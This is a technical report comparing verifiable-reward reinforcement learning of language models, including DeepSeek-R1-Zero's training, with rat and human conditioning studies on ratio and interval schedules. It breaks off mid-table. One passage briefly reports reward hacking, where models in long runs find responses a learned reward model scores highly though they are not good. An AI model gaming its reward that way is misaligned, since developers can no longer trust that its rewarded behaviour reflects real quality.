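# Verifiable outcome rewards in reinforcement learning of language models for reasoning: how closely reward follows the answer

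## What a verified outcome reward is and what contingency means

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts a problem in mathematics or programming, the program tests the final result, and training makes the passing attempts more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced the name. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses a reward model, which is a second network that learns from human comparisons to predict which response people will prefer. *Tulu 3* kept that method's objective but replaced the reward model with a verification function.

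Psychologists have long studied a similar arrangement in animals. A rat presses a lever, a machine delivers food according to some rule, and the rule influences whether the rat later presses because it wants the food or out of habit. Verified rewards look like one of these rules, but how close the similarity is depends on what happens between the program scoring an answer and the model's weights changing.

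### One problem, sixteen attempts

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it trained its reasoning models, reproduces part of a model's work on a competition-style question. For a > 1, the question asks for the sum of the real solutions of

√(a − √(a + x)) = x

The only real solution is (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2, so that is also the sum. For a = 3 it equals 1, which is correct because √(3 − √4) = 1.

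A language model reads the question and writes its response as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and draws one according to those probabilities. The *policy* is this whole assignment of probabilities. Training changes the probabilities by adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine them. An *attempt*, also called a rollout or trajectory, is one complete response, including the reasoning and the final answer. Because each draw is random, the same model can solve the equation on one attempt and keep a spurious root on the next.

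DeepSeek sampled 16 attempts at each question. A set of attempts at one question is called a *group*. Each training step used 32 questions, or 512 attempts. A program called the *checker* decides which attempts pass. For mathematics, it compares the model's final answer, which the model must write in a fixed format such as a box, with the known answer. For programming, it runs the model's code on test cases.

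The reward then takes one of two values. *F-GRPO* (2026) describes a reward that depends only on whether the final result is correct, typically 1 for a correct attempt and 0 or −1 for an incorrect one. Faulty algebra that happens to end in the right expression therefore earns 1, while a sound derivation with a slip in its last line earns 0.

The *success rate*, p, is the probability that an attempt drawn from the current policy passes. It depends on both the model and the problem, and it changes as the weights change. It can't be observed directly, so it has to be estimated from a sample of attempts. If 4 of 16 attempts at the equation pass, the estimate is 0.25 with a standard error of about 0.11, so 16 attempts give only a rough idea of how hard the problem is for the model.

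### The policy-gradient rule and its baseline

Training turns these verdicts into changes in the weights θ by the policy-gradient rule:

change in θ ∝ A · ∇ log π(y | x)

Here x is the problem, y is an attempt, and π(y | x) is the probability that the policy produces that attempt. The gradient ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction to move the weights to make the attempt more probable. A is the *advantage*, a single number that scores the attempt. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the gradient gives the update a direction and the advantage gives it a size and a sign. A positive A makes the attempt more likely, a negative A makes it less likely, and an A of zero has no effect.

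The probability of an attempt is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. When the whole attempt gets one reward, the simplest version of the rule multiplies every term by the same number, as *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) notes. The token that fixed the sign of a square root therefore gets the same score as a comma three lines earlier.

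Williams (1992) introduced this family of rules under the name REINFORCE in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) give the derivation for token sequences in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*. The aim is to raise the expected reward, which is the sum over all possible attempts of π(y | x) · r(y), where r(y) is the reward for attempt y. Only π depends on the weights. Since ∇π = π · ∇ log π, the gradient of the expected reward equals the average of r(y) · ∇ log π(y | x) over attempts drawn from the policy. No computer could go through every possible response to the equation, but it can estimate this average from 16 sampled ones. The checker can be any program because the derivation never differentiates the reward.

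The raw reward could therefore serve as A, and on average it would move the weights in the right direction. But individual updates would be noisy, and with some rewards they would be misleading. Williams considers a unit that chooses between two outputs, both of which earn a positive reward. If the rewards are 2 and 1, whichever output the unit produces becomes more probable, even the worse one, and an unlucky run can leave the unit permanently stuck on the worse output. Subtracting 1.5 from both rewards gives the better output +0.5 and the worse one −0.5, so every update moves towards the better output.

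The number subtracted from the reward is the *baseline*, b, and the result is the advantage. Subtracting b does not change the expected gradient. The average of b · ∇ log π(y | x) over attempts is b times the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities, and that sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero. This argument assumes that b does not depend on the attempt whose reward it is subtracted from.

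A natural baseline is the expected reward, which for rewards of 1 and 0 is the success rate. In the group with 4 passes out of 16, the mean reward is 0.25, so each pass gets an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. If 12 attempts had passed, each pass would get 0.25 and each failure −0.75. Each attempt with the rarer outcome therefore counts for more. Using the group mean slightly violates the independence requirement, since each attempt contributes a sixteenth of the mean, but this only multiplies the average update by 15/16.

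Which baseline is best remains unsettled. Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, call the expected reward optimal because it minimises the variance of the updates. They estimate it by tracking each problem's success rate across training steps, so they need only one attempt per problem. However, a different baseline minimises the variance when the size of the gradient is related to the reward. Williams knew of this baseline, which is harder to estimate, and cited simulations by Peter Dayan in which it brought only a slight gain in speed. The expected reward seems good enough in practice.

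Choosing between 0 and −1 as the reward for a failure amounts to choosing a baseline. Subtracting one half from rewards of 1 and 0, then doubling the results, gives rewards of 1 and −1. Once training subtracts the group mean, the two conventions differ only in scale.

### Contingency

Psychologists measure how far a reward depends on behaviour by its *contingency*, usually written ΔP:

ΔP = P(reward | response) − P(reward | no response)

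Rewards can be frequent even when contingency is zero. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* (Vaghi, Cardinal and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment with such cases. Volunteers could press the space bar or leave it alone in each of the 120 one-second periods that made up a block. In some blocks, a period with a press brought a 25-pence reward with probability 0.6 and a period without one brought nothing, so ΔP was 0.6. In others, the probability was 0.6 with or without a press, so ΔP was 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. A volunteer could expect 72 rewards in one of these blocks whether they pressed in every period or never pressed at all.

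The 27 healthy volunteers pressed in 51% of the seconds in their first block, where ΔP was 0.6, and in 26% in the next, where it was zero. When the two conditions were repeated later in shuffled order, they pressed in 62% and 29% of the seconds. In these later blocks, they also rated how strongly pressing caused the reward, on a scale from −100 to 100, lower when ΔP was zero (10) than when it was 0.6 (56). The same study found that people who know a contingency do not always act on it. The ratings of 27 patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder showed intact knowledge of the contingencies, yet the patients pressed more than the healthy group when ΔP was only 0.3.

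Rats respond to contingency too. In *The effect of contingency upon the appetitive conditioning of free-operant behavior*, Hammond (1980) trained 57 rats to press a lever for water and set the probability of reward separately for seconds with and without a press. When free water made reward as likely without a press as with one, reducing the contingency to zero, the rats pressed less, even though a press was as likely as before to be followed by water.

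The policy-gradient rule has a similar sensitivity, and a small case shows it exactly. Suppose the only thing a model decides is whether to test its solutions for spurious roots, which it does with probability q, and let a single weight set the log-odds of testing. The gradient for that weight is 1 − q when the model tests and −q when it does not. Multiplying each by the reward and averaging gives

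average change ∝ q(1 − q) · [P(pass | test) − P(pass | no test)]

and the bracket is ΔP. If testing lifts the chance of a pass from 0.2 to 0.5, the weight rises on average. If the model passes nine times in ten either way, it stays put on average, however many rewards come in. Williams made the general point when he described such rules as measuring the correlation between variations in behaviour and variations in reward. The qualification "on average" matters, since in any one group of 16 the attempts with a test may do better by luck, and the weight will move anyway.

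ΔP is defined only once we specify what counts as the response. If the response is a final answer that matches the known one, a faultless checker gives ΔP = 1 − 0 = 1, the highest possible value. If the response is a particular reasoning step, ΔP is the change in the probability of passing when that step is included, which can be large, zero or negative. In animal experiments, a rat can leave the lever alone and the experimenter can decide what happens when it does, but a model in training always produces some attempt, so "no response" can only mean a different attempt.

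### The rule as written and the rule as it acts

Suppose all 16 attempts at the equation pass. A wrong answer would still have earned 0, so the contingency between answer and reward is still 1. But the group's mean reward is also 1, so every advantage is zero and the 16 rewards do not change the weights. The same happens when all 16 fail. Xu and Ding consider such groups a waste of computation and data.

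The baseline can make just as much difference when the results are mixed. *One Offset, Two Directions* (2026) sorts the attempts in a group by solution strategy and shifts the baseline according to how each subgroup did, with an adjustable coefficient. At one setting, each attempt is compared with the mean of the whole group, and at another, with the mean of its own subgroup. Suppose 4 attempts substitute a new variable and all pass, while 12 square both sides repeatedly and all fail. Against the whole-group mean, the passing attempts have an advantage of 0.75 and the failing ones −0.25, so training favours substitution. Against the subgroup means, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, even though the question, the checker and the 16 verdicts are the same.

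The reward rule as written, meaning the check, is distinct from the rule as it acts on the weights. In this report, *effective contingency* means how strongly the update depends on whether an answer passed, after training has compared, rescaled and filtered the rewards. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the algorithm that DeepSeek used, subtracts the group's mean reward and also divides by the spread of the group's rewards, which changes the effective contingency further.

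The distinction matters because, in animals, the way reward depends on action seems to affect behavior more than the amount of reward does. In *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, Perez and Dickinson (2019) call an action goal-directed when it rests on a belief that the action causes an outcome and a desire for that outcome. A rat whose lever pressing is goal-directed presses less once it no longer wants the food, while a rat pressing out of habit continues. In the experiments they review, goal-directed action develops more readily under ratio schedules, where each response has the same chance of reward however much time has passed, than under interval schedules, where reward becomes available only after a delay. They conclude that the probability of reward per response is unlikely to be the main cause of this difference.

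As defined, a verified reward has the ratio form, because it depends on the answer and waiting earns nothing. The comparison with animals raises the questions of whether the reward still has that form after training has processed it, and whether the form affects how the trained model behaves.

The analogy could fail. A rat tastes the pellet and can lose its appetite for it, but the reward in this kind of training is a number that scales a change in the weights and is never part of the model's input, so it is unclear what devaluing it would involve. Williams pointed out that REINFORCE builds no model of how reward depends on behaviour, and in the reinforcement-learning accounts that Perez and Dickinson discuss, goal-directed control depends on a model of what actions lead to. By that standard, verified rewards might be expected to train habits, whatever schedule they resemble. But the network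 may represent what earns a pass even though the rule that adjusts its weights does not, because a language model has already learned a great deal from text about tests, graders and correct answers before this training starts.

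## Rats rewarded on ratio and interval schedules

On a ratio schedule, reward depends on how many times the rat presses. On an interval schedule, a pellet becomes available after some time has passed, and the rat's next press delivers it. On a random-ratio 20 schedule (RR-20), each press has a 1 in 20 chance of reward. On a random-interval 60-second schedule (RI 60-s), each second brings a 1 in 60 chance that a pellet becomes available. Variable-ratio and variable-interval schedules are similar, and also fix only the average number of presses or the average length of time required.

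A *feedback function* gives the rate of reward, Y, that results from a rate of responding, B. For ratio schedules, Perez and Dickinson write it as

Y = nB

where n is the chance of reward per response. Researchers still debate the exact function for interval schedules, but a widely accepted form is

Y = B / (tB + a)

where t is the programmed interval and a depends on how the animal spaces its responses. Inverting this gives 1/Y = t + a/B, so the average time between pellets is the programmed interval plus a times the average gap between presses. If the rat presses at random moments, a is 1, because once a pellet is available the rat takes one average gap to collect it.

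With n = 0.05, t = 1 minute and a = 1, the two functions give:

| Presses per minute | Pellets per minute, RR-20 | Pellets per minute, RI 60-s |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 40 | 2.00 | 0.98 |
| 60 | 3.00 | 0.98 |

At 20 presses a minute, the two schedules deliver pellets at almost the same rate. A rat that doubles its rate to 40 presses a minute gets 60 more pellets an hour on the ratio schedule, but only between one and two more on the interval schedule.

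A longer pause before a press also raises its chance of reward on RI 60-s, but not on RR-20. On RI 60-s, a press one second after the previous press has about a 2% chance of reward, and a press after thirty seconds has about a 40% chance. On RR-20, the chance is 5% after either pause.

### Testing what the rat is pressing for

*Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) tested whether rats press a lever because they want the pellet it produces, which a high rate of pressing does not show. Hungry rats pressed a lever for one kind of pellet, sugar or grain, and received the other kind free. The experimenters then removed the lever and made the rats ill after they ate one of the two kinds, until they refused it. For some rats this was the pellet they had earned, and for others it was the free one. When the experimenters returned the lever, the rats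 that now refused the earned pellet pressed less than the others. Since both groups had been ill and refused one food, the difference must come from what the rats had learned about which pellet the lever produced.

The lever produced no pellets during this test. If it had, even a rat pressing purely out of habit could have learned to press less, because it would have received the food it now disliked just after pressing. In the classic theory of habit, which goes back to Edward Thorndike, a reward strengthens the link between a situation and a response, but the animal keeps no record of what the reward was. Such a rat can adjust only by experiencing the bad outcome after it presses. Withholding the pellets prevents this, so a difference between the groups reflects what they learned in training.

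The test is better at detecting goal-directed action than habit. If pressing falls, the rat must have connected the lever with the pellet, but if it doesn't, the rat may be acting out of habit or the procedure may not have made the food unappealing enough. *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026) suggests that weak devaluation explains some apparent habits in people. The study used monetary rewards in place of food and, like several earlier attempts, failed to reproduce a well-known finding that long training makes people's responses more habitual.

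### Matching the rewards

Three earlier studies of rats, published between 1974 and 1980, had found no effect of devaluation. As Perez and Dickinson point out, all three used variable-interval schedules, while the 1981 experiment used a variable-ratio schedule. The schedule might therefore explain the different results, but comparing the two directly is complicated because rats usually press faster on ratio schedules. The two groups may therefore also differ in how many pellets they get per minute or per press.

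Dickinson, Nicholas and Adams (1983) dealt with this by *yoking*, which means using one animal's results to set another's rewards. Researchers can do the same with language models by giving one copy the rewards that another has earned. The 1983 study included two comparisons.

In the first experiment, the experimenters worked out how often each interval rat's presses had produced a pellet and gave a partner rat a ratio schedule with the same probability. Devaluing the pellets reduced pressing in the ratio rats but not in the interval rats. A difference in reward probability can't explain this result, but a difference in pellets per minute still could, because at equal probability a rat that presses faster gets more food.

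In the second comparison, the ratio rats set the pellet rate, and their interval partners received pellets at the same rate per minute. Again, devaluation affected only the ratio rats, so they were the goal-directed ones even though each of their presses was less likely to earn a pellet. Their chance per press was lower because they pressed faster than the interval rats for the same number of pellets. For example, a ratio rat that presses 40 times a minute for 2 pellets has a 5% chance per press, while a partner that presses 20 times a minute for 2 pellets has a 10% chance.

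Therefore, neither the probability nor the rate of reward can explain both results. Other laboratories have since repeated the basic finding many times. People's beliefs seem to follow a similar pattern. Perez and Dickinson describe an investment game, run by Phil Reed in 2001, in which participants judged a key press more effective at causing the outcome under ratio than under interval training, whether Reed matched the probabilities or the rates.

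### The rate-correlation account

In 1985 Dickinson proposed that the shape of the feedback function explains the difference. On this account, an animal remains goal-directed as long as it experiences a correlation between how much it responds and how much reward it gets. A ratio schedule provides this correlation, but an interval schedule provides very little of it because its feedback function is nearly flat at the rates at which rats usually press. Dickinson explained the effect of long training in the same way, arguing that a practised animal responds so steadily that it no longer sees what happens when its rate changes.

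Perez and Dickinson turned this into a model with two systems and published its final form in 2020. The goal-directed system remembers the latest 20 samples of experience, each 20 seconds long, and correlates the number of presses in each sample with the number of pellets. If memory held only four samples, with 5, 10, 15 and 20 presses, and those presses earned 1, 2, 3 and 4 pellets, as they might on a ratio schedule, the correlation would be 1. If they earned 1, 2, 2 and 1, as they might on an interval schedule, it would be 0. The goal-directed strength, g, is a weighted average of the current correlation and earlier ones.

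The habit system updates its own strength, h, after each press:

rewarded press: h increases by α₊ · [1 − (h + g)]

unrewarded press: h decreases by α₋ · (h + g)

The two learning rates, α₊ and α₋, are positive, and α₊ is larger because most presses on these schedules go unrewarded. A reward adds less strength when the total is already high, because the animal then expects it. Neither of these two lines has a term for what the reward was.

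The probability of responding, p, depends on the sum of the two strengths:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−τ(I·g + h − C)))

I is 1 while the animal wants the outcome and 0 after a complete devaluation, and τ and C set the steepness and midpoint of the curve. Devaluation therefore removes g and leaves h. Perez and Dickinson chose a sum because, in the 1983 results, the ratio rats pressed about as much after devaluation as the interval rats with the same reward probability, as if they had lost a goal-directed component and kept an equal habit.

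In simulations with matched reward probability, g reached about 0.4 by the third session on the ratio schedule and stayed close to zero on the interval schedule. With more sessions, h grew, pressing became steadier and g declined on the ratio schedule too. The model therefore predicts that long training produces habits even on ratio schedules, as Christopher Adams reported in 1982.

Once pellets stop coming and none remain in memory, the model has no correlation to compute, so g stays at its last value while h falls. The model therefore makes a less obvious prediction, that a rat that has stopped pressing will still connect the lever with its pellet. Robert Rescorla had found this in 1993, when devaluation affected a response about equally whether or not the rats had gone through a period without reward.

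Some evidence from people also supports this. *Instrumental behavior in humans is sensitive to the correlation between response rate and reward rate* reports more responding on ratio than on interval schedules with either kind of matching. It also found no difference in responding between two kinds of interval schedule with equivalent correlations but different reward probabilities. However, these experiments measured how much people responded, which need not reflect how far they were acting for the sake of the outcome.

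### Experiments that separate correlation from schedule

The most direct challenge comes from Garr, Bushra and colleagues (2019), in *Goal-directed control on interval schedules does not depend on the action-outcome correlation*. They kept all the rats on random-interval schedules and varied the correlation between response rate and reward rate across groups. They found that the density of reward affected whether the rats pressed out of habit, but the correlation did not. In their first experiment, devaluation reduced pressing whether the correlation was strong or weak. In the second, rewards were sparser, and the rats seemed to press out of habit, again regardless of the correlation.

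Their third experiment confirmed the effect of density and showed that it depends on the amount of training. *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* (Hu, Fujimaki and colleagues, 2025) reports that after moderate training, rats on an RI 15-s schedule were sensitive to devaluation and rats on an RI 45-s schedule were not, but after prolonged training the RI 45-s rats became sensitive too. This is the opposite of the usual account, in which practice turns actions into habits. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* (2017) reports a similar result on a random-interval schedule, where rats were sensitive to devaluation after 16 training sessions but not after 2 or 8.

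Long training on ratio schedules has also failed to produce the habits that the model predicts. *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules* (Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues, 2021) found that rats on random-ratio and fixed-ratio schedules stayed goal-directed, and even seemed to become more so. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* (2017), ten rats that earned sucrose with every fifth press were sensitive to devaluation after 5, 22 and 43 sessions.

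*A re-examination of responding on ratio and regulated-probability interval schedules* (Pérez, Aitken and colleagues, 2018) measured the correlations that 36 rats experienced and found that they approached zero as training went on, under both ratio and interval schedules. According to the model, the ratio rats should then have been pressing almost purely out of habit, but the study did not include a devaluation test to check this. The finding makes it harder to defend the model by arguing that the rats whose pressing stayed goal-directed for 43 sessions may have kept varying their pace and so kept experiencing a correlation. If the correlation usually vanishes within 20 sessions, it is difficult to see how it could sustain goal-directed pressing for that long.

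A simpler explanation of why rats press faster on ratio schedules is that ordinary interval schedules reward pauses. In the same study, Pérez and colleagues used a special interval schedule that sets the chance of reward for the next press from the average of the previous 50 gaps between presses. If a rat has been pressing every 2 seconds on a 60-second schedule, the chance is 1 in 30, whether the next press comes at once or after a pause. Rats on this schedule pressed about as fast as rats on RR-20, while rats on an ordinary interval schedule pressed more slowly, despite getting a similar number of pellets per minute. Rewarded pauses therefore seem to account for much of the difference in speed, although in an earlier experiment rats pulled a chain faster on the ratio schedule than on this special one.

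### Two levers instead of one

An experiment by Kosaki and Dickinson (2010) shows that rewarded pauses do not explain the difference in goal-directed control. One group of rats could choose between two levers, one for grain pellets and one for sugar solution, both on interval schedules, which reward pauses. A second group had a single lever that produced one of these foods on the same schedule, while the other food arrived free at the same rate. After 20 sessions, devaluation reduced pressing in the choice group but made no difference in the single-lever group, which pressed out of habit. The choice group responded to devaluation even when only one lever was present at the test, so the effect came from training.

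The result refutes the idea that interval schedules inevitably produce habits, but it is consistent with rate-correlation theory. The rats switched levers about every 10 seconds, so each lever had stretches with no presses and no pellets, and stretches with both. This is enough to maintain a correlation between pressing and pellets.

Hu and colleagues tested whether free switching was necessary. Each of their three experiments trained 24 male rats for 15 sessions, with the two levers presented one at a time. In the first experiment, each lever produced its own food and was available for three 5-minute periods per session. Half the rats trained on variable-interval 15-second schedules and earned about 1,400 rewards in total. The other half moved up to 90-second schedules over the first few days and earned about 470. Devaluation reduced pressing in the 90-second group but not in the 15-second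 group, though the evidence that it affected the groups differently was weak (p = 0.09).

The 15-second rats had also earned three times as many rewards, so the second experiment swapped the totals, giving the 15-second rats about 470 rewards and the 90-second rats about 1,400. Both groups were sensitive to devaluation. Frequent reward alone therefore does not make rats habitual, and neither do 1,400 rewards if they come slowly. Only the 15-second rats in the first experiment, whose rewards were both frequent and numerous, became habitual.

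In the third experiment, both levers produced the same pellets, one on a 15-second schedule for 235 pellets in total and the other on a 90-second schedule for 700. Devaluing the pellets reduced pressing on both levers, especially the 15-second one. Yet relative to their earlier rates, rats with devalued pellets still pressed the 15-second lever more than the 90-second lever. Hu and colleagues suggest that frequent reward strengthens the goal-directed and habitual components at the same time, though they acknowledge that this is speculative.

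These findings fit the rate-correlation model poorly. In the second experiment, each lever in the 90-second group was available for about 24 minutes at a time, while the memory in Perez and Dickinson's simulations lasted 400 seconds. For most of those 24 minutes, the simulated animal would remember only one lever, so it would have no switching to learn from. Hu and colleagues note that the theory would need a larger memory that connects separate episodes.

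### Other explanations

Garr and colleagues give more weight to *contiguity*, meaning how closely reward follows action. On a rich interval schedule, most presses come shortly before a pellet, even if they did not produce it, while on a lean schedule a press may come a minute before one. This fits both the effect of density and an experiment by Urcelay and Jonkman (2019), in which delaying food by 20 seconds abolished sensitivity to devaluation. But the correlation model also predicts the effect of delay, because a late pellet falls into a different memory sample from the press that earned it. The 2021 ratio experiment counts against a simple contiguity account, because its groups differed in contiguity early in training and still showed equal goal-directed control.

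Uncertainty about timing could matter too. In the fourth of the 2019 experiments, goal-directed control was stronger and appeared sooner when the interval was fixed than when it was random. Perez and Dickinson instead attribute results of this kind to a correlation between pressing and reward, which persists on a fixed interval because rats pause after each pellet and speed up as the next one approaches.

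Predictability seems to have the opposite effect when it concerns whether reward is available at all. Hu and colleagues cite several studies in which a light or tone that reliably signalled available reward encouraged habits, perhaps because the animal no longer had to attend to what it was doing. In the 2017 lever-insertion study, rats working for sucrose soon became insensitive to devaluation when the lever was inserted at the start of each trial, but not when it was always present. The effect of uncertainty therefore depends on what the animal is uncertain about.

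Even the division into two systems is open to question. In *Habit formation viewed as structural change in the behavioral network*, Yamada and Toda (2023) built a model in which every response is goal-directed. A simulated animal picks a goal and takes the shortest path to it through a network of responses such as sniffing, grooming and pressing. With heavy training, pressing becomes a hub, so the animal passes through it on the way to other goals even when the pellet is worthless. The model reproduces the effects of schedule, training and choice. Another model, in which habits involve no stored values, also predicts the difference between schedules, although Perez and Dickinson object that it needs arbitrary assumptions to do so.

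The 1983 result is fairly secure. With one lever and moderate training, ratio schedules often produce goal-directed control where interval schedules with matched rewards do not. The cause is still disputed, and it matters more for language models than the result does. If the cause is the correlation between response rate and reward rate, verified rewards have no equivalent, because the training program fixes the number of attempts at each problem and a model can't earn more by trying more often. If cues that signal available reward encourage habits, training in which every attempt begins with a problem looks closer to the separate trials of the lever-insertion study than to free pressing. The habit system is the part of Perez and Dickinson's model that most resembles the policy-gradient rule. With equal learning rates, the two lines of its update rule reduce to α · [r − (h + g)], where r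 is 1 for a reward and 0 otherwise. The bracketed term is reward minus expected reward, which is the same form as the advantage.

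## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: a model rewarded for every correct answer

In January 2025, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason from verified rewards alone. Developers usually begin by training a model to imitate written solutions, but DeepSeek skipped this stage because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model tried. Training started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a network with 671 billion weights that had learned only to predict text. The better-known DeepSeek-R1 went through further stages, including imitation and training on human preferences. Because R1-Zero was rewarded for almost nothing except correctness, it is a good test of how closely verified rewards resemble a ratio schedule.

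### What earned a reward

The reward was the sum of two equally weighted parts. The accuracy part was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The format part rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between a pair of tags. If the format part is also worth 1, an attempt with the tags earns 2 if the answer is correct and still earns 1 if the answer is wrong. But once every attempt in a group has the tags, the format part adds the same amount to each reward and cancels out when training subtracts the group's mean.

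The questions covered mathematics, programming, science and logic. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to determine. The programming problems had hidden tests of both correctness and speed, so a correct but slow program could fail. The science questions were multiple choice with four to eight options, so a blind guess passes 12.5% to 25% of the time. The chance of guessing correctly lowers the contingency between reasoning and reward. If careful reasoning passes 90% of the time, ΔP for reasoning instead of guessing among four options is 0.9 − 0.25 = 0.65. For a question with a numerical answer, where a guess almost never passes, ΔP is close to 0.9.

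DeepSeek did not use a learned reward model for these questions because, in long training runs, a model tends to find responses that a reward model scores highly even though they are not good, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Retraining the reward model to correct for this would also have taken a lot of computation. When DeepSeek later used reward models to make R1 more helpful, it confined them to the last 400 of 1,700 training steps because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

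Current open models still use rewards of this kind, often alongside scores from other models. DeepSeek's latest report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), recommends simple rules or test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes using verifiable rewards to improve a model's tool use. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes rule-based rewards for code, logic and multiple-choice questions, with a language model as a fallback judge for mathematics and science.

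### What the run produced

The run lasted 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. It went through the training questions 1.6 times, and the model attempted each question only about 26 times on average, far fewer times than a rat presses a lever in a conditioning experiment.

DeepSeek tracked progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students in which every answer is a whole number. Accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human participant's. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%.

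The responses also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and the model increasingly went back over its work and tried other approaches. Training makes longer responses and checking more likely if they help the model answer correctly, even though the reward measures neither. The base model must already have checked its work occasionally, since training can only strengthen what a model sometimes does. DeepSeek acknowledges that the base model had learned from a great deal of mathematics and code, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, so the reward does not fully explain how R1-Zero reasons.

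The reward also did not depend on language, and R1-Zero occasionally mixed Chinese and English in one response. When DeepSeek trained R1, it added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance.

### Where the comparison with ratio schedules holds

In R1-Zero's training, every correct answer earned the accuracy reward, regardless of how many other attempts succeeded. At a success rate of p, a step of 512 attempts earns 512p accuracy rewards on average. If the training questions were as hard as the AIME, this would be about 80 at the start of the run and 399 at the end. The total is proportional to the number of correct answers, B, as in the ratio function Y = nB with n equal to 1.

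Macmillan's *Chapter 64. Schedules of Reinforcement* defines the psychological term *continuous reinforcement* as rewarding every instance of the desired behaviour. R1-Zero's reward is continuous if we count only correct answers as responses, but intermittent if we count every attempt. At the AIME success rates, the share of attempts rewarded would rise from about one in six to nearly four in five.

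R1-Zero's training seems better described as continuous reinforcement of correct answers than as the increasingly generous random-ratio schedule that the second count suggests. On RR-20, the equipment selects at random which presses produce a pellet, so a rat can get more pellets only by pressing more. In R1-Zero's training, the answer determines the reward, apart from any errors by the checker, and chance enters through how the model samples its tokens. The model therefore gets more reward by answering better. A closer equivalent would be to give a rat a pellet for every press above a certain force, which would teach it how hard to press.

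Verified rewards also share the ratio schedule's indifference to time. In reinforcement learning, the *return* at step t is the sum of the rewards from that step onwards, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ:

G_t = r_t + γ·r_(t+1) + γ²·r_(t+2) + …

Wang and colleagues point out that when the only reward comes at the last token and the discount factor γ is 1, the return at every token equals that reward, however long the attempt. If γ were 0.9999, the return at the first token of a 10,000-token attempt would be 37% of the reward. A correct answer also earns a reward of 1 whether it follows another correct answer or a long series of failures.

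An experiment with a voice assistant shows how a model can change when its reward ignores timing. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) trained a model that can call tools, such as a calculator, while the user is still speaking. Reinforcement learning without a reward for acting early improved accuracy, but the model largely stopped calling tools before the user had finished. On one measure, early calls fell from 100% to 21%. Retraining with a reward for acting early raised them to 61%, with the same overall accuracy of 80%.

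### Where it breaks down

The clearest difference from a ratio schedule is that the developers, not the model, set the number of attempts. *K2-Horizon* reports 8 attempts per prompt for following instructions and 128 for using tools. With 16 attempts in every group, the number of responses never varies, so the correlation central to Perez and Dickinson's model is undefined. Counting only correct answers as responses makes the correlation exactly 1 by definition, so it doesn't measure what the model has learned.

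A model can still vary how much work it does within an attempt, and here the payoff does level off. Suppose each approach to a problem has a 20% chance of working, independently of the others, and the model always recognises a correct solution. With k approaches, the chance of passing is

p = 1 − 0.8^k

This is 20% for one approach, 59% for four, 83% for eight and 97% for sixteen. Doubling the number of approaches from eight to sixteen adds only 14 percentage points. The curve has the same general shape as the one for an interval schedule, but for a different reason, which is that each attempt can earn only one accuracy reward. So the same training can look like a ratio schedule across attempts and more like an interval schedule within a single attempt.

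*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) distinguishes between changing a language model through the text it is given and changing it through training that alters its weights. R1-Zero's rewards affected it only through training. Each attempt began with a new question and no record of earlier attempts or their scores. The effect on the weights was also delayed, because DeepSeek sampled 8,192 attempts at a time before dividing them among 16 updates.

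The comparison with animals still has some value. Schulz and Scheuber treat reward training over many steps in a software environment as the setting that corresponds to an animal experiment, because the outcomes depend on the agent's own actions. But the model cannot work out how reward depends on behaviour by watching rewards arrive, as a rat can, so any such knowledge has to be in the weights or come from the text of the question.

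The length of a response from R1-Zero affects its accuracy reward only if the response reaches the token limit without an answer, in which case it earns none. The limit was 32,768 tokens until step 8,200, when DeepSeek raised it to 65,536. Accuracy and response length both jumped at that point. DeepSeek attributes the jump to the change, which suggests that the old limit had been hurting the model's performance, but it does not report a parallel run that kept the old limit.

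A length limit can determine whether training seems to have worked. One of the K2-Horizon models learned to search the web within a limit of 96,000 tokens, and the share of attempts that ran out of space rose from 14.3% to 22.4%. Its average reward rose from 55.4% to 61.8% if these attempts are left out, but only from 47.6% to 47.9% if they count as zero. Other developers penalize length more gradually. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a different length penalty for each of the model's reasoning modes, so that it reasons briefly in one mode and at length in another.

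On an interval schedule, a longer wait makes the next response more likely to earn a reward. A length limit or penalty does not create such a schedule, because it makes a long response riskier or less valuable.

### What an interval-like reward would look like

An interval-like rule would make rewards available at a fixed pace, however many correct answers the model gave. In the simplest version, each group of 16 attempts has one reward, which goes to a correct attempt chosen at random. The training step then plays the part of the interval. If the attempts are independent, the average number of rewards per group is 1 − (1 − p)^16, compared with 16p under the usual rule:

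| Success rate | Rewards per group, usual rule | Rewards per group, interval-like rule | Chance that a correct attempt earns the reward, interval-like rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.8 | 0.56 | 70% |
| 10% | 1.6 | 0.81 | 51% |
| 25% | 4.0 | 0.99 | 25% |
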